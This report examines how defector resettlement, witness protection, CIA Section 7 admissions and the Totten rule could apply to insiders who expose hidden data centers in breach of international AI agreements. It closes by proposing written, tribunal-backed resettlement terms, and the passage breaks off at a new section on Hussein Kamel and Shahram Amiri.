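# Relocating defectors and witnesses: what existing programs offer for protecting people who report AI violations

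## What relocation programs do and who might need one

Relocation programs move people whose information has put them in danger to places where they are unlikely to be found. States run such programs for witnesses against organized crime and for foreign officials who defect, and international criminal courts run them for witnesses to atrocities. The household usually moves too, and the family may get new names and papers, a home, schooling, and money until it can support itself. A move to another country with permanent residence and help starting a new life is usually called resettlement.

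People who study how to verify international AI agreements have begun to list this kind of protection as a verification tool. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections alongside software and hardware checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further by including asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and it rates such programs as highly feasible within a year. The reporting channels are easier to provide than asylum, which works only if a state will admit the whistleblower and their family and they can leave their own country.

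### An engineer with evidence

An AI reporter is an insider who gives a government or an international body evidence of a breach of an AI agreement. A hypothetical example is an engineer who maintains cooling equipment for a state-owned company. Her country has joined an agreement that requires every member to declare its large data centers, but it did not declare the one where she works. She can prove this with the site's coordinates, delivery records for the chips and photographs of the halls. The officials who would investigate a leak answer to the government that hid the site. She lives with her partner and two children, and her parents live in another city.

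The engineer's evidence is valuable because it gives verifiers the location of an undeclared site. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that a state can show inspectors what happens at a declared site but can hardly show that no undeclared site exists. Verifiers therefore base their work on the declarations and search for omissions at the same time.

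*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find a hidden data center besides insider reports: inspections, documents from data center suppliers, satellite and infrared images, and open sources such as social media posts. It is uncertain how much an insider would add to these. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites figures from other industries in which whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. The analogy is loose, because a fraudulent company, unlike a government hiding a data center, does not control the police.

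She would naturally take her evidence to an international AI body, an organization that verifies whether states keep an AI agreement. No such body exists. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) found no multilateral organization with technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) describes a new organization whose aims are cooperation and governance, with no stated role in verification. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification, but their statement creates no agency (*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

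### Measures short of relocation

Relocation is expensive for the state and very hard on the family, so authorities try everything else first. *Good Practices for the Protection of Witnesses in Criminal Proceedings* (2008), a manual from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), starts with a police escort to the courtroom, a temporary stay in a safe house or testimony by video. It lists permanent relocation with a new identity last, and only "if necessary".

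The cheapest protection for the engineer is anonymity. Criminal courts can conceal a witness's identity with pseudonyms, closed hearings, screens and voice distortion, and can delay disclosing the witness's name for as long as possible. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)9* (2022), a set of non-binding standards for its member states, treats full anonymity as exceptional and advises courts against basing a conviction solely or decisively on anonymous evidence. A verification body could require less from an anonymous source, since a tip only has to direct inspectors to a building, and what they find there can replace the tipster's testimony.

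An inspection can expose the engineer even if nobody leaks the engineer's name. Suppose sixty people know what the building is for, and nine of them could have seen the delivery records. If the inspection shows that someone shared information from those records, the security service has only nine suspects.

Legal help and income support protect against a different danger, retaliation by the employer. Ganz and Koch want the law to give whistleblowers their attorney fees, doubled back pay and compensation for lost equity (shares and similar holdings). Self-reported data they cite put median pay for engineers at the AI company Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, including roughly $245,000 to $317,000 (44–57%) in equity. They also want the law to protect close relatives from retaliation and to grant temporary lawful presence to foreign employees who would otherwise lose their visas along with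 their jobs.

All of this depends on a court that will rule against the company and a government that will enforce the ruling. An engineer who reports her own employer, a private laboratory in a country with independent judges, probably needs a good lawyer and some savings. The engineer at the hidden data center, however, would be suing the state in its own courts. Money from a foreign supporter might support her family after a dismissal, but a transfer from abroad would also give investigators a clue.

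A short stay abroad is useful when the danger will fade, for instance after a hearing, or once the government has admitted to the site and has less reason to silence anyone. She could leave on a work trip or a family holiday and wait. But she eventually has to go home, and if she brings only her partner and children, her parents remain within reach while she is away.

These measures are not enough when the threat comes from someone who knows her name or will soon work it out, can reach her anywhere in the country, and will still want to harm her after the matter closes. The Council of Europe has a similar test, reserving relocation and changes of identity for people who need protection beyond the trial, where nothing less will keep them and those close to them safe.

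### The seven stages of a relocation

The process starts with a threat assessment, followed by admission, departure, legal status, identity change, support and exit from the program. The order can change in an emergency. For example, the Council of Europe allows for urgent, provisional protection before formal admission.

Officials begin a threat assessment by asking who might harm the person, what means they have, how inclined they are to use violence and whether they have used it before. The Council of Europe separates this from risk assessment, which covers how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much the person's information matters. The International Criminal Court likewise pairs a security risk assessment with an individual one, according to *Witness Protection Measures at the ICC*. In the engineer's case, the adversary is a government with close to unlimited means inside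 the country. The main unknown is how far it would go, since some governments would fire her, some would jail her, and a few would send someone to harm her.

The assessors also have to decide who is at risk. The Council of Europe counts partners, children, grandchildren, parents and siblings among the people close to a witness. The engineer's parents therefore belong in the assessment even though they live elsewhere, since a government could still find them if it couldn't find her.

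At admission, officials decide whether to take the case. The Council of Europe's criteria include the person's role in the case, the relevance of her contribution, the seriousness of the offence and of the threat, her willingness and suitability, and the risk she brings to the program and the community around her. Officials should also ask whether other evidence that exposes nobody would be enough. If satellite images and a supplier's invoices already establish what the building is, the right decision may be to reject the engineer's application and leave her out of the case entirely. That may also be safest for her, provided she has not yet talked.

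People must give informed consent before they are admitted. The program and the person entering it commonly sign a protection agreement, which sets out what the program will provide and what the family must do, such as staying off social media. Everyone admitted, including relatives, is then a protected person. The Council of Europe also wants the staff who protect a witness to be separate from those who build the case, because an investigator could otherwise use the witness's safety as leverage.

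The number of people under protection grows quickly when a program takes in whole families. Someone who reports an AI violation and has a partner, two children and two parents brings six people to protect. A program that takes one such family a year has an annual intake of six people. If nobody leaves for ten years, its caseload, the number of people under protection at one time, reaches sixty.

The engineer's case differs most from an ordinary witness's at departure. A national program moves a family from one city to another with police help. In the engineer's case, the police are the danger, and six people have to cross a border that the adversary controls. Two of them are elderly, and two are in school, where teachers notice absences. The Council of Europe advises the authorities involved to start cooperating, where possible, before anyone contacts or interviews the first witness. For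 someone reporting an AI violation, that would mean having an exit plan before the first serious conversation, because that conversation could expose her.

Once abroad, the family needs legal status. Only the host state, the country that takes them in on behalf of another state or an international body, can grant them residence. International organizations have no territory, so even the International Criminal Court depends on host states. Some states sign a relocation agreement, a standing arrangement under which they may accept witnesses from an international court. Without one, officials have to negotiate the terms while the family waits. The Council of Europe encourages its members to agree on common principles for immigration procedures and financing, and to specify the legal basis of each residence permit.

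Some families then change identity, receiving new legal names and documents, and the link to the old ones is sealed. Specialists also build a "legend", a life story that holds up when a neighbor or an employer asks ordinary questions, and may delete what they can of the person's digital past. An identity change is especially hard for an engineer because her degrees, patents and references are all in her old name.

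Programs support a relocated family during the years it takes to settle. The Council of Europe lists legal, vocational, educational, psychological and social assistance, with money where appropriate, and sets eventual self-sufficiency as the goal. A program can meet that goal and keep an AI engineer's family safe, yet leave them with far less than the pay Ganz and Koch report for such engineers.

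Protection ends when the threat has faded, when the protected person chooses to leave the program, or when the authorities withdraw it. The Council of Europe says protection may last for a limited period or for life, and that authorities should revoke it if a cooperating offender deliberately commits a new crime. If the engineer's right of residence ends along with her monthly payments, leaving the program could mean being sent back to the people she fled.

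### Three kinds of program

Existing programs relocate people for different purposes, and the terms they offer depend on the purpose. Intelligence resettlement rewards a source and gives a government time to question her at length about what she knows. Its typical client is a defector, a person who leaves a state's service or territory and cooperates with another state. Few people are resettled this way; US law caps one such route at 100 people a year. Witness protection exists to secure testimony, so it is organized around a criminal case. Refugee-style settlement takes in a whole group of people. The clearest example is South Korea's program for people who escape from the North, for which a farmer with no secrets can qualify as readily as an official.

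| Kind of program | Who decides | Who pays | How long protection lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence resettlement | An intelligence service, together with the authorities that control immigration | The government that wants the information, often from a secret budget | By arrangement in each case, sometimes for life |
| Witness protection | Authorities that national law or a court's rules designate, often with a specialized protection unit | The state or court that needs the testimony | As long as the threat persists, for a fixed period or for life |
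| Refugee-style settlement | Immigration or settlement officials, under public rules | The host state's ordinary budget, sometimes with help from charities | Support usually for a fixed period; residence can become permanent |

The engineer fits none of these well. An intelligence service is the most likely of the three to get her across a border, and it doesn't need a trial to justify helping her. But accepting its help makes her a defector. Her government can then dismiss the photographs as the work of a hostile service, and other parties to the agreement may hesitate to rely on them.

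Witness protection would leave the evidence of someone who reports an AI violation less open to challenge, but she may not count as a witness. The Council of Europe defines a witness as a person with information relevant to criminal proceedings, and a breach of an AI agreement may not be a crime anywhere. The standards for protecting whistleblowers are much weaker. UNAFEI, the UN's crime-prevention institute for Asia and the Far East, deals with whistleblowers under a separate heading and recommends that states consider protecting them from "unjustified treatment", which fits workplace retaliation such as demotion better than the danger of being hunted down.

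Refugee-style settlement would not depend on the quality of her evidence or her usefulness, so she could stay even if the inspectors found an empty hall. But these programs mostly receive people who have already escaped, and she and her family are still at home.

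## The US authority to admit and resettle defectors

American law provides a way to admit someone like the engineer, who is still at home and has information a foreign government wants. Section 7 of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets three officials give a foreigner and their immediate family permanent residence in the United States, even if immigration law would otherwise keep them out. Intelligence officers call the provision PL-110, because the act was Public Law 110. It appears in the U.S. Code as section 3508 of *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

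### The text of Section 7

The three officials are the director of the CIA, the attorney general and the "Commissioner of Immigration and Naturalization". All of them have to agree, so the CIA cannot admit anyone on its own. The commissioner's post no longer exists because Congress abolished the Immigration and Naturalization Service, and the Department of Homeland Security took over its work in 2003. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Admission of essential aliens; limitation on number* (2019) mention the abolition but don't name the official who now signs in the commissioner's place, presumably a senior immigration official at Homeland Security.

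They must find either that admitting a particular person serves national security or that it is "essential" to the country's intelligence work. The first ground is much looser, because many more admissions could serve national security than could be essential to intelligence work. Neither ground requires a crime, a trial, past work for the United States or danger to the person. The section does not define either phrase or include a procedure for a foreigner to apply or appeal.

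Anyone the officials approve gets permanent residence "without regard to their inadmissibility under the immigration or any other laws". This waiver mattered in 1949, when immigration law excluded communists. A declassified draft history, the CIA's *Essential to the Furtherance of the National Intelligence Mission*, describes the section as the main legal way around that bar. The waiver covers only admission. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, who ran the CIA at the time, acknowledged to the attorney general that the government could still deport people for things that happened after they arrived.

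The section also does not define "immediate family." In The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Business of Exfiltrating Spies*, Joseph Augustyn, who ran the CIA's resettlement center from 1999 to 2001, says that defectors often bring a spouse and children, and that the agency decides case by case whether to include a mother-in-law or other relative who lives with them. The engineer's parents live in another city, so she could not count on bringing them.

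The annual ceiling is 100 people, including relatives, which is enough for 25 households of four. If the CIA also brought out the engineer's parents, her family would take six places, and the ceiling would allow sixteen families of that size a year.

### Why the CIA asked for the power

After the Second World War, American intelligence officers made promises they had no legal means to keep. Zsolt Aradi, a Hungarian, had worked in Italy for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor. When he wanted to move to America with his family, his former colleagues wrote him glowing references. But the State Department issued visas by national quota, and in November 1946 Aradi was number 202 in the Hungarian line, with his wife and children in the upper 200s of the German one. They left Germany in the spring of 1948.

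By then his employers had tried to stop their officers from making such offers. A staff memorandum of September 1946 warned that no US official could guarantee entry or citizenship to any foreigner, and that earlier promises had caused "serious embarrassment". Instead, the CIA in Germany passed off some former agents as refugees so that the International Refugee Organization would resettle them, often in South America. It smuggled out the most sensitive cases disguised as American soldiers on leave, at a cost of $1,200 to $1,500 each.

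The House Judiciary Committee considered the section immigration law and planned to move on the House floor to strike it from the bill that became the 1949 act. In a memorandum of March 2, the CIA (1949) asked the staff of the House Armed Services Committee to keep it. The agency wanted to admit only a "very limited number" of people, and it reported that the State Department, the Displaced Persons Commission and the INS agreed that no existing or proposed immigration law would meet its needs. It also insisted that the section was unrelated to the humanitarian bills then before Congress.

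That argument succeeded, and it still affects who can benefit. Because Section 7 serves the government's need for information, someone in mortal danger who has nothing the United States wants must seek asylum or refugee admission instead.

### How often the government has used it

The CIA admitted only two people under the section in 1949 and 1950 combined. Its directors reported the numbers each quarter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In 1983 the Senate intelligence committee asked for a full account, and the CIA gave Congress a total for 1949 to 1982 and a yearly average. Censors removed both figures from the history before releasing it. No official annual figures for later years appear to be public.

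The unofficial numbers come from former officials. David Wise reported in *It's Cold Coming Out* (New York Times Magazine, 1989) that Clair George, a former head of CIA operations, had privately put the number of defectors in the program at about 750, including some from as far back as the Second World War. Augustyn spoke of "high hundreds" of open cases in an interview with The Washington Times (2021). The newspaper said it was unlikely that the CIA had ever reached the ceiling.

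Judging roughly by George's figure, the ceiling of 100 places a year seems to have been enough, even during the Cold War. Over the forty years to 1989, his 750 works out to an average of under 20 people a year if it included relatives, or about 75 if it counted only the defectors and each brought three relatives. The true average could be higher or lower, because the count may leave out people who had died, and some of the 750 probably came in by other routes.

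### Life after admission

Officers spend the first months debriefing the defector about everything they know. Counterintelligence officers also try to establish whether the defector is genuine or a plant. Viktor Gundarev, a KGB colonel who defected in Athens in 1986, spent several months in debriefing at a safe house near Washington. The CIA then passed him to its resettlement office, which moved him to another city with his partner and his seven-year-old son.

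That office is now the National Resettlement Operations Center. According to Augustyn, it provides a house, "a pretty good stipend", a school for the children, English lessons where needed and, in most cases, new identities. The family has some say in where it lives. The center also finds work for the defector, though rarely anything like the old job. It tells children not to contact anyone from their former life, and sometimes tells adults to cut off a mother or brother. Augustyn said the CIA remains responsible for defectors until they die and does not expel them for breaking the rules, whereas the US Marshals can expel protected witnesses for doing so.

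Augustyn was describing his own program, and others have been less impressed. William Geimer, who ran the Jamestown Foundation, a private group that helped defectors, told Wise that the CIA sorted defectors into classes. The "110s", mostly intelligence officers and people who had spied for the United States, were well paid and supported for life, but the agency did not tell them the support was permanent, because uncertainty made them easier to control. The "55s", who were diplomats, military officers and government officials, got partial support. Students, artists and minor officials got "a hearty handshake". Geimer was in open conflict with the CIA when he said this, but the cases Wise collected fit his account. One KGB officer received nearly a million dollars, then lost it after entrusting it to an adviser the agency had recommended, while a Soviet graduate student who spoke three languages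 washed dishes in a Manhattan noodle restaurant.

Gundarev had the better kind of deal, which paid more than $30,000 a year, but he was so unhappy that he threatened to go back. He complained that the CIA had taken more than two years to get his family green cards and Social Security numbers. He also said he could not look for work because he had no documents in his new name showing his past employment. The CIA replied that he had rejected its efforts to find him a job and that some of his other complaints were false. The engineer would have the same difficulty because her degrees are in her old name.

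Citizenship normally takes five years, and Wise reported that Soviet defectors who had belonged to the Communist Party could wait another five. A provision of immigration law, 8 U.S.C. 1427(f), cuts the wait to one year for people who have made an "extraordinary contribution" to US intelligence. The CIA director could recommend only five people a year for this exception. Gundarev believed the agency had promised him early citizenship, but officials familiar with his case denied it. Other defectors made the same complaint, and some former agents have sued over promises they say the CIA broke.

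### The S visa

The Immigration and Nationality Act also offers informants the S visa, which Congress designed around criminal cases. Up to 200 people a year can receive one for critical information about a criminal organization, if their presence is essential to an investigation or prosecution. Another 50 a year can receive one for information about terrorism, but they must also be in danger and eligible for a State Department reward. A law enforcement agency has to sponsor the application.

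The S visa has stricter terms than Section 7. It lasts at most three years, during which the holder must report to the authorities every quarter and can be deported if convicted of any crime that carries a year or more in prison. The holder also gives up most rights to contest deportation, and can become a permanent resident only if the information contributed substantially to the case. The terms for relatives are more generous than Section 7's, since the law expressly lets officials admit parents and married children.

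The engineer would struggle to qualify, because a government that hides a data center from inspectors is not a criminal organization in the ordinary sense. But if smugglers broke American export law to supply the chips, her delivery records might give prosecutors a case and a reason to sponsor her.

### Yurchenko and the Senate inquiry

Vitaly Yurchenko was in charge of KGB spying in North America when he defected in August 1985. He gave the CIA information about two Soviet spies, Edward Lee Howard, formerly of the CIA, and Ronald Pelton, formerly of the National Security Agency. Three months later he walked away from his CIA escort in a Washington restaurant. He reappeared at the Soviet embassy two days after that, told reporters that the Americans had kidnapped him, and flew home. (Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, gave a similar account on his own return in 2010.)

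George Shultz, the secretary of state, called the kidnapping story "totally false". That same week, officials suggested to the Los Angeles Times (1985) that Yurchenko had changed his mind or that the KGB had sent him in the first place. Wise found that most counterintelligence officials believed the defection was real. A love affair seems to have been a major reason for his return. The CIA had arranged for him to meet the woman in Montreal, but the meeting went badly and, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), left him despondent. Many CIA officials conceded in Time's *The Spy Who Returned to the Cold* that his handlers had never formed a strong bond with him.

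Yurchenko could leave so easily partly because of an earlier scandal. The CIA had locked up Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, for more than three years, much of it in a windowless concrete cell, while interrogators tried and failed to make him confess to being a plant. Wise reports that the agency was afterwards very careful to respect defectors' civil rights, and so nobody stopped Yurchenko at the restaurant.

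A program that lets defectors leave has to accept that some will go home and denounce it. How much this damages their evidence depends on how far it relies on their word. Pelton was still serving a life sentence in 1989, despite what Yurchenko had told the press. Likewise, the engineer's coordinates would remain useful if she recanted after inspectors had found the building. But if the case rested on her word about what the building was for, her government could end the case by having her recant on television.

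In October 1987 a Senate subcommittee under Sam Nunn held hearings on how the government treated defectors from the Soviet bloc. Its staff had found that the CIA, the INS and the State Department often failed to question defectors adequately or to help them adjust financially and psychologically. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Tightens Watch on Soviet Defectors* reported that the failures were worst for lower-level people such as scientists. William Webster, then the CIA director, testified that his agency was responsible only for high-ranking defectors useful to national security. He agreed with Nunn that there was a "vacuum" in the handling of most others.

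The staff found that most defectors seemed to wish that somebody had squeezed them "a little more", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US vacuum in handling Soviet defectors*. This was nearly the opposite of what the Soviet press often claimed, that America squeezed defectors like lemons and threw them away. Officials never questioned some of them, and others spent years in odd jobs. Webster described doctors and professors who could not practice or teach because they lacked American credentials. He told the senators that he had assigned many more officers to defectors, and by 1989 the CIA had added an outside board to hear their grievances. Gundarev's complaints that summer still helped set off new inquiries in the Senate and the House.

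### Whether an AI reporter would qualify

The engineer could meet the national security ground if American officials regarded the hidden data center as a threat. Her evidence would also fit the definition of a defector that a CIA committee wrote in 1949, which covered people able to add "valuable new or confirmatory information" about the Soviet world. It would be harder for her to show that she is valuable enough to them. Augustyn reserves PL-110 for people who have "contributed significantly" to American security, and gives the example of a Russian official who spied for ten years. She has one secret, which loses much of its value if satellites have already found the building. She might end up among the 55s, or among the scientists whom the Senate staff found neglected.

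Someone at the CIA would first have to want the cooling engineer, and that person might prefer that she stay where she is. When Gundarev, a KGB colonel, asked to defect, the CIA's station chief in Athens followed the rulebook and asked him to remain in his post as a spy. He refused, and the agency took him anyway. The engineer would have less bargaining power than a colonel, and each extra month of taking photographs would put her in more danger.

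Section 7 gives an international AI body no role. The body could recommend a defector, but the decision would belong to three officials who all serve the American president. They would probably welcome an insider from a rival's secret program, but one from an ally's program would be an embarrassment. A foreign engineer who reported a violation by an American laboratory or the US government itself would be asking for shelter from the side she had accused. An American who reported such a violation could not use Section 7, because it applies only to foreigners.

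Congress has written a more specific power for nuclear informants into a law that rewards people for information about illicit nuclear weapons and material. Under the U.S. Code's *Aliens; waiver of admission requirements*, a foreigner whose information earns such a reward can receive permanent residence, along with immediate family, if the secretary of state, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence jointly find it in the public interest. The clause sets no annual limit. Congress could write a similar one for people who report undeclared data centers, which would give the engineer a published standard to check before she took the risk. She would still need those officials' approval and someone to get her family out.

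## Whether a secret promise of resettlement can be enforced

Suppose the CIA does want the engineer, and one of its officers promises her a house, new papers and an income for life if she brings out the delivery records. If the agency later stops paying, American courts will refuse to hear her complaint. The Supreme Court set this rule in a case about a Civil War spy and confirmed it in 2005, when it ruled against a couple who said they had entered the country under Section 7, the CIA's power to admit foreigners outside the immigration rules.

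### The Totten rule

In July 1861 William Lloyd agreed with President Lincoln that, for $200 a month, he would go south, count Confederate troops and obtain plans of forts. He stayed behind enemy lines for the whole war and sent reports to the president. Afterwards the government paid only his expenses, though at the agreed rate it owed him about $9,000. After Lloyd died, the administrator of his estate sued for the money.

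The lower court split evenly over whether a president could make such a contract. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court had no doubt that he could, but it held that the contract could not be enforced in court. The government was free to keep its promise to Lloyd, but nobody could make it do so. Justice Field wrote that both sides must have understood that "the lips of the other were to be for ever sealed". He reasoned that a trial would expose the secret service and the people in it, and that suing was itself a breach of the agreement. A secret agent therefore had to depend on whatever the officials in charge of the department's contingent fund chose to award.

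### What the CIA promised the Does

The couple in *Tenet v. Doe*, a 2005 U.S. Supreme Court case, sued as John and Jane Doe. The government neither confirmed nor denied their story, so the facts in the case are what the couple alleged.

John Doe was a senior diplomat for a Cold War enemy of the United States. While posted to a third country, he and his wife asked someone attached to the American embassy to help them defect. According to their lawyers, Hale and Alaniz, in *Response to Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, CIA officers held them in a safe house for nearly 12 hours, long enough to make returning to their own embassy very dangerous. The officers wanted them to go back anyway and spy for a fixed period. In return, the CIA would bring them to America and "ensure financial and personal security for life", which the officers said the law required. When the period ended, the agency pressed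 them to do riskier work before bringing them out.

They arrived with new names and false histories. The CIA paid them $20,000 a year plus housing and health care, and later raised the stipend to $27,000. John Doe found professional work in 1987, in his late forties. As his salary rose, the agency cut the stipend to keep their total income at $27,000, so in the year from April 1992 it paid only $3,500. He says that when he asked, officials told him the payments would resume if he lost his job.

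His employer laid him off in February 1997 after a merger. He was in his mid to late fifties, and the CIA had invented his résumé and restricted the jobs he could take. He wrote to his contact, and nearly four months later the CIA replied with a letter thanking him and expressing regret that no funds were available. Later that year an agency representative gave a different reason, saying that the couple had already received enough for their services.

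When their unemployment benefits ran out, the Does went to live with a relative in a former Eastern bloc country, where living was cheaper. John Doe found a job there, but it brought him into contact with a man he knew as a former, and perhaps current, officer of the state security service. Doe quit at once because, he said, his old country had sentenced him to death or life in prison. The couple soon returned to the United States.

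The CIA let the couple appeal to its director and then to the Helms Panel, a group of former agency officials. It gave their lawyers security clearances but refused to show them the rules for appeals or for resettlement. The lawyers therefore argued about the value of the couple's spying, and later learned that this was the wrong test. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded that both appeals failed, but Hale and Alaniz wrote that the director offered benefits for at most a year if the couple gave up all other claims. The couple never received those benefits. When their lawyers said they would have to go to court, a CIA lawyer asked, "how are you going to get around Totten?"

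### How the courts ruled

The Does tried to get around it by arguing that the CIA had violated their constitutional right to due process, instead of making a contract claim. They asked for a fair hearing inside the agency and monthly payments in the meantime. In *Doe v. Tenet* (2000), Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed some of their claims and refused to order the payments, but let the due process claims proceed.

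The CIA had at first claimed not to know the term "PL-110" for Section 7. It then filed a statement in which William McNair, an official who reviewed its records for release, said that no law or policy obliged it to support anyone for life. McNair acknowledged that the CIA had made one firm commitment to the Justice Department, that people it admitted under Section 7 would not become dependent on public support before they were citizens or eligible for citizenship. The Does were already citizens. The agency also produced censored extracts from its regulations. Hale and Alaniz wrote that these made the safety of resettled people a "continuing obligation" and provided for lifelong aid where age, health or need justified it. When Hale asked what a resettled person could do if the agency refused protection, McNair said he did not know the procedure.

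Lasnik decided that the claims deserved a trial, and in 2003 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The Los Angeles Times' *Pair Who Claim to Be Spies Can Sue CIA, Court Rules* reported the decision as a victory for the couple, but the judges warned that the Does might still get nothing, even if everything they alleged was true.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in March 2005. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Totten rule bars any suit that depends on proving a secret espionage relationship, no matter "the clothing in which alleged spies dress their claims". The Does could not show that the CIA owed them a hearing without proving they had spied for it.

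Rehnquist argued that even a small chance of exposure could deter sources. He also warned that former spies might sue hoping the CIA would pay to keep its operations out of court, a tactic known as graymail. And if the government claimed secrecy in some cases but not in others, outsiders could work out which plaintiffs had been spies. He added in a footnote that neither Section 7 nor the regulations the Does cited contained an enforceable commitment to support anyone, so the couple might have lost even if the Court had allowed a trial.

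### State secrets and the CIA's own employees

The appeals court had wanted the CIA to use the state secrets privilege, which keeps particular evidence out of a case but does not always end it. Under the leading precedent, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the department must personally consider the material before claiming the privilege. A judge then decides whether the claim is justified, and the plaintiff may try to win with the remaining evidence. Under *Totten*, the judge dismisses the suit on the complaint alone, and no official has to justify the secrecy.

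The Does also relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Webster v. Doe* (1988), brought by a different John Doe, a covert technician whom the CIA fired in 1982 after he told a security officer he was gay. The law let the agency's director dismiss anyone whenever he "shall deem" it advisable, and the Court held that this left judges no standard for reviewing the decision under ordinary administrative law. Courts could still hear the technician's constitutional claims.

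Hale and Alaniz argued that a covert employee's work is as secret as a spy's. Rehnquist, who wrote both opinions, replied that the CIA acknowledged employing the technician, so his suit did not reveal the relationship itself. The engineer would lack that acknowledgment unless the agency chose to give it. Even employees may gain little from Webster. *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has not reviewed security-clearance decisions even for constitutional error, though several of its judges seem open to reconsidering that practice.

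### Remedies outside court

According to the government's brief in *Tenet v. Doe* (Clement, Keisler and colleagues, 2004), a source could still negotiate payment in advance, take a dispute to the CIA's inspector general, or rely on the agency's wish to be known for keeping its promises.

Payment in advance is the best of these, since the source already has the money if the relationship breaks down. But few people can demand it before they have delivered anything, and a large deposit could expose an engineer still living at home. A lump sum can also disappear, as one KGB officer's did.

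An inspector general can investigate and report to the director and Congress, but cannot order the agency to pay. Hale and Alaniz disputed that the Does could use this remedy at all and asked the government to withdraw the argument that they could, but the government repeated it in its main brief. The agency's reputation is even weaker protection, because a broken promise damages it only if future sources hear about it, and secrecy makes that less likely. An internal appeal could in principle restore a stipend, but the Does went through two rounds of appeal and received no payment.

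Congress can do the most. Its intelligence committees can question the CIA in private, and it can pass a bill to compensate a single family. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, pointed out in 2005 that Congress could also change the Totten rule and let courts enforce such promises under procedures that protect secrets. But it is hard to get Congress to act for someone who is hiding under a false name and cannot campaign in public.

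### What protected witnesses can enforce

A witness in a criminal case gets more in writing than the Does did. Under section 3521 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the attorney general must normally sign a memorandum of understanding with each adult before protecting them. It includes a grievance procedure, which must allow someone uninvolved in the case to resolve complaints. The attorney general can end protection for a substantial breach, after giving notice and reasons, but no court can review that decision. The law also shields the government from civil liability for granting or refusing protection. The government openly acknowledges these witnesses' role, so secrecy cannot be the only reason for keeping judges out, and officials also want to be free to remove people.

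Britain has let judges hear a source's claim partly in secret. Martin McGartland informed on the IRA for the police in Northern Ireland and moved to England after the group discovered he was an informer. A gunman shot him there in 1999. He and his partner later sued the government for failing to look after him properly, and in 2015 the Court of Appeal upheld the use of closed hearings in their case. In a closed hearing, a judge can examine the secret evidence and a security-cleared lawyer argues for the claimant, but the claimant is kept out and cannot answer evidence they have not seen.

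The European Court of Human Rights went further in *R.R. and Others v. Hungary* (2012). Hungary had removed a family from witness protection because the father, who was in prison, had stayed in touch with criminals. The court ruled that this violated his partner's and children's right to life, because the authorities had not shown that the danger to them was over. If the engineer resettled in a state under that court's jurisdiction, her family could use the same argument without proving what an intelligence officer had promised. The argument would help them keep police protection or a cover identity, but it would probably not restore a stipend.

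### The case for the bar, and the reply

Secrecy protects sources as well as officials. The Does' lawsuit revealed that a former senior diplomat and his wife were living in the Seattle area, which would have helped anyone looking for them. A trial could have exposed more, including how the CIA recruited them and who else was involved. Even if the Does accepted the risk to themselves, they could not accept it on behalf of the other people involved.

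The government also presented the rule as even-handed. At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument (2005), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor asked whether the government was equally unable to enforce such an agreement, and its lawyer, Paul Clement, agreed that it was. But this equality does little to protect the source, because the CIA can stop paying a spy who lies to it, while a spy cannot take back information the agency already has.

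Judge Andrew Kleinfeld of the appeals court believed that Totten required dismissing the Does' case, but he wrote that little could harm the recruitment of spies more than doubt about whether they would get what they were promised. If the couple's account was true, he added, the injustice to them also harmed American security.

The need for secrecy justifies closed hearings, but it is a weaker reason for denying a hearing. McNair testified that he regularly took part in legal proceedings involving classified information, and the Does had asked for a hearing inside the CIA. The government objected that a court order for such a hearing would confirm that they had been spies. A standing tribunal that anyone in the program could use, and that kept its list of cases secret, would largely avoid this problem because it could hear a case without a public order.

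The argument for total secrecy is also weaker for an AI reporter whose evidence has led to an inspection, because her government may already know who she is and that she has left. Her address is then the main secret still worth protecting, and a tribunal can decide whether she is owed money without publishing it.

### Terms for an AI reporter's agreement

The engineer needs a written agreement, made before she hands over the evidence that gives her bargaining power. An official with authority to commit the government should sign it. It should name the relatives it covers and state how much the family will receive, how the amount will rise with prices, and what happens if she loses her job. John Doe's oral assurances on that last point turned out to be worthless. The agreement should also list the grounds for ending support and require proof that the danger has passed before anyone withdraws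 protection. She cannot safely keep a copy at home, so a lawyer or another trusted third party abroad should hold one for her.

A resettlement agreement should name a tribunal independent of the service that made the promise, with the power to examine secret files and order payment. The tribunal would need to pay for a security-cleared lawyer for the person who reported, because the lawyers for the Does in Tenet v. Doe had donated more than $1.6 million worth of work before the Supreme Court took the case. It should also be able to keep the person's stipend going during a dispute. In the United States, a clause allowing the person to sue would probably not be enough, because they would still have to prove the secret relationship in court. Congress would have to pass a law creating the tribunal. An international AI body would need to waive its legal immunity for such claims.

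Finally, someone has to set the money aside in advance. A promise to top up a salary costs little while the source is working. The CIA paid the Does $3,500 in 1992–93, but would have owed them $27,000 a year once John Doe lost his job, or $540,000 over 20 years before interest and inflation. A fund that covers only the expected top-ups would run short if the source lost the job. The reserve should therefore cover the full income, and a trustee outside the agency should hold it so that a budget cut or an official's change of mind about the value of the source's evidence can't stop the payments.

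## Two weapons insiders who went home: Hussein Kamel and Shahram Amiri

A source with a guaranteed income may still go home. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, and Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, both left their countries and later returned, as the KGB officer Vitaly Yurchenko did. Kamel died three days after his return, and Iran hanged Amiri six years after his.

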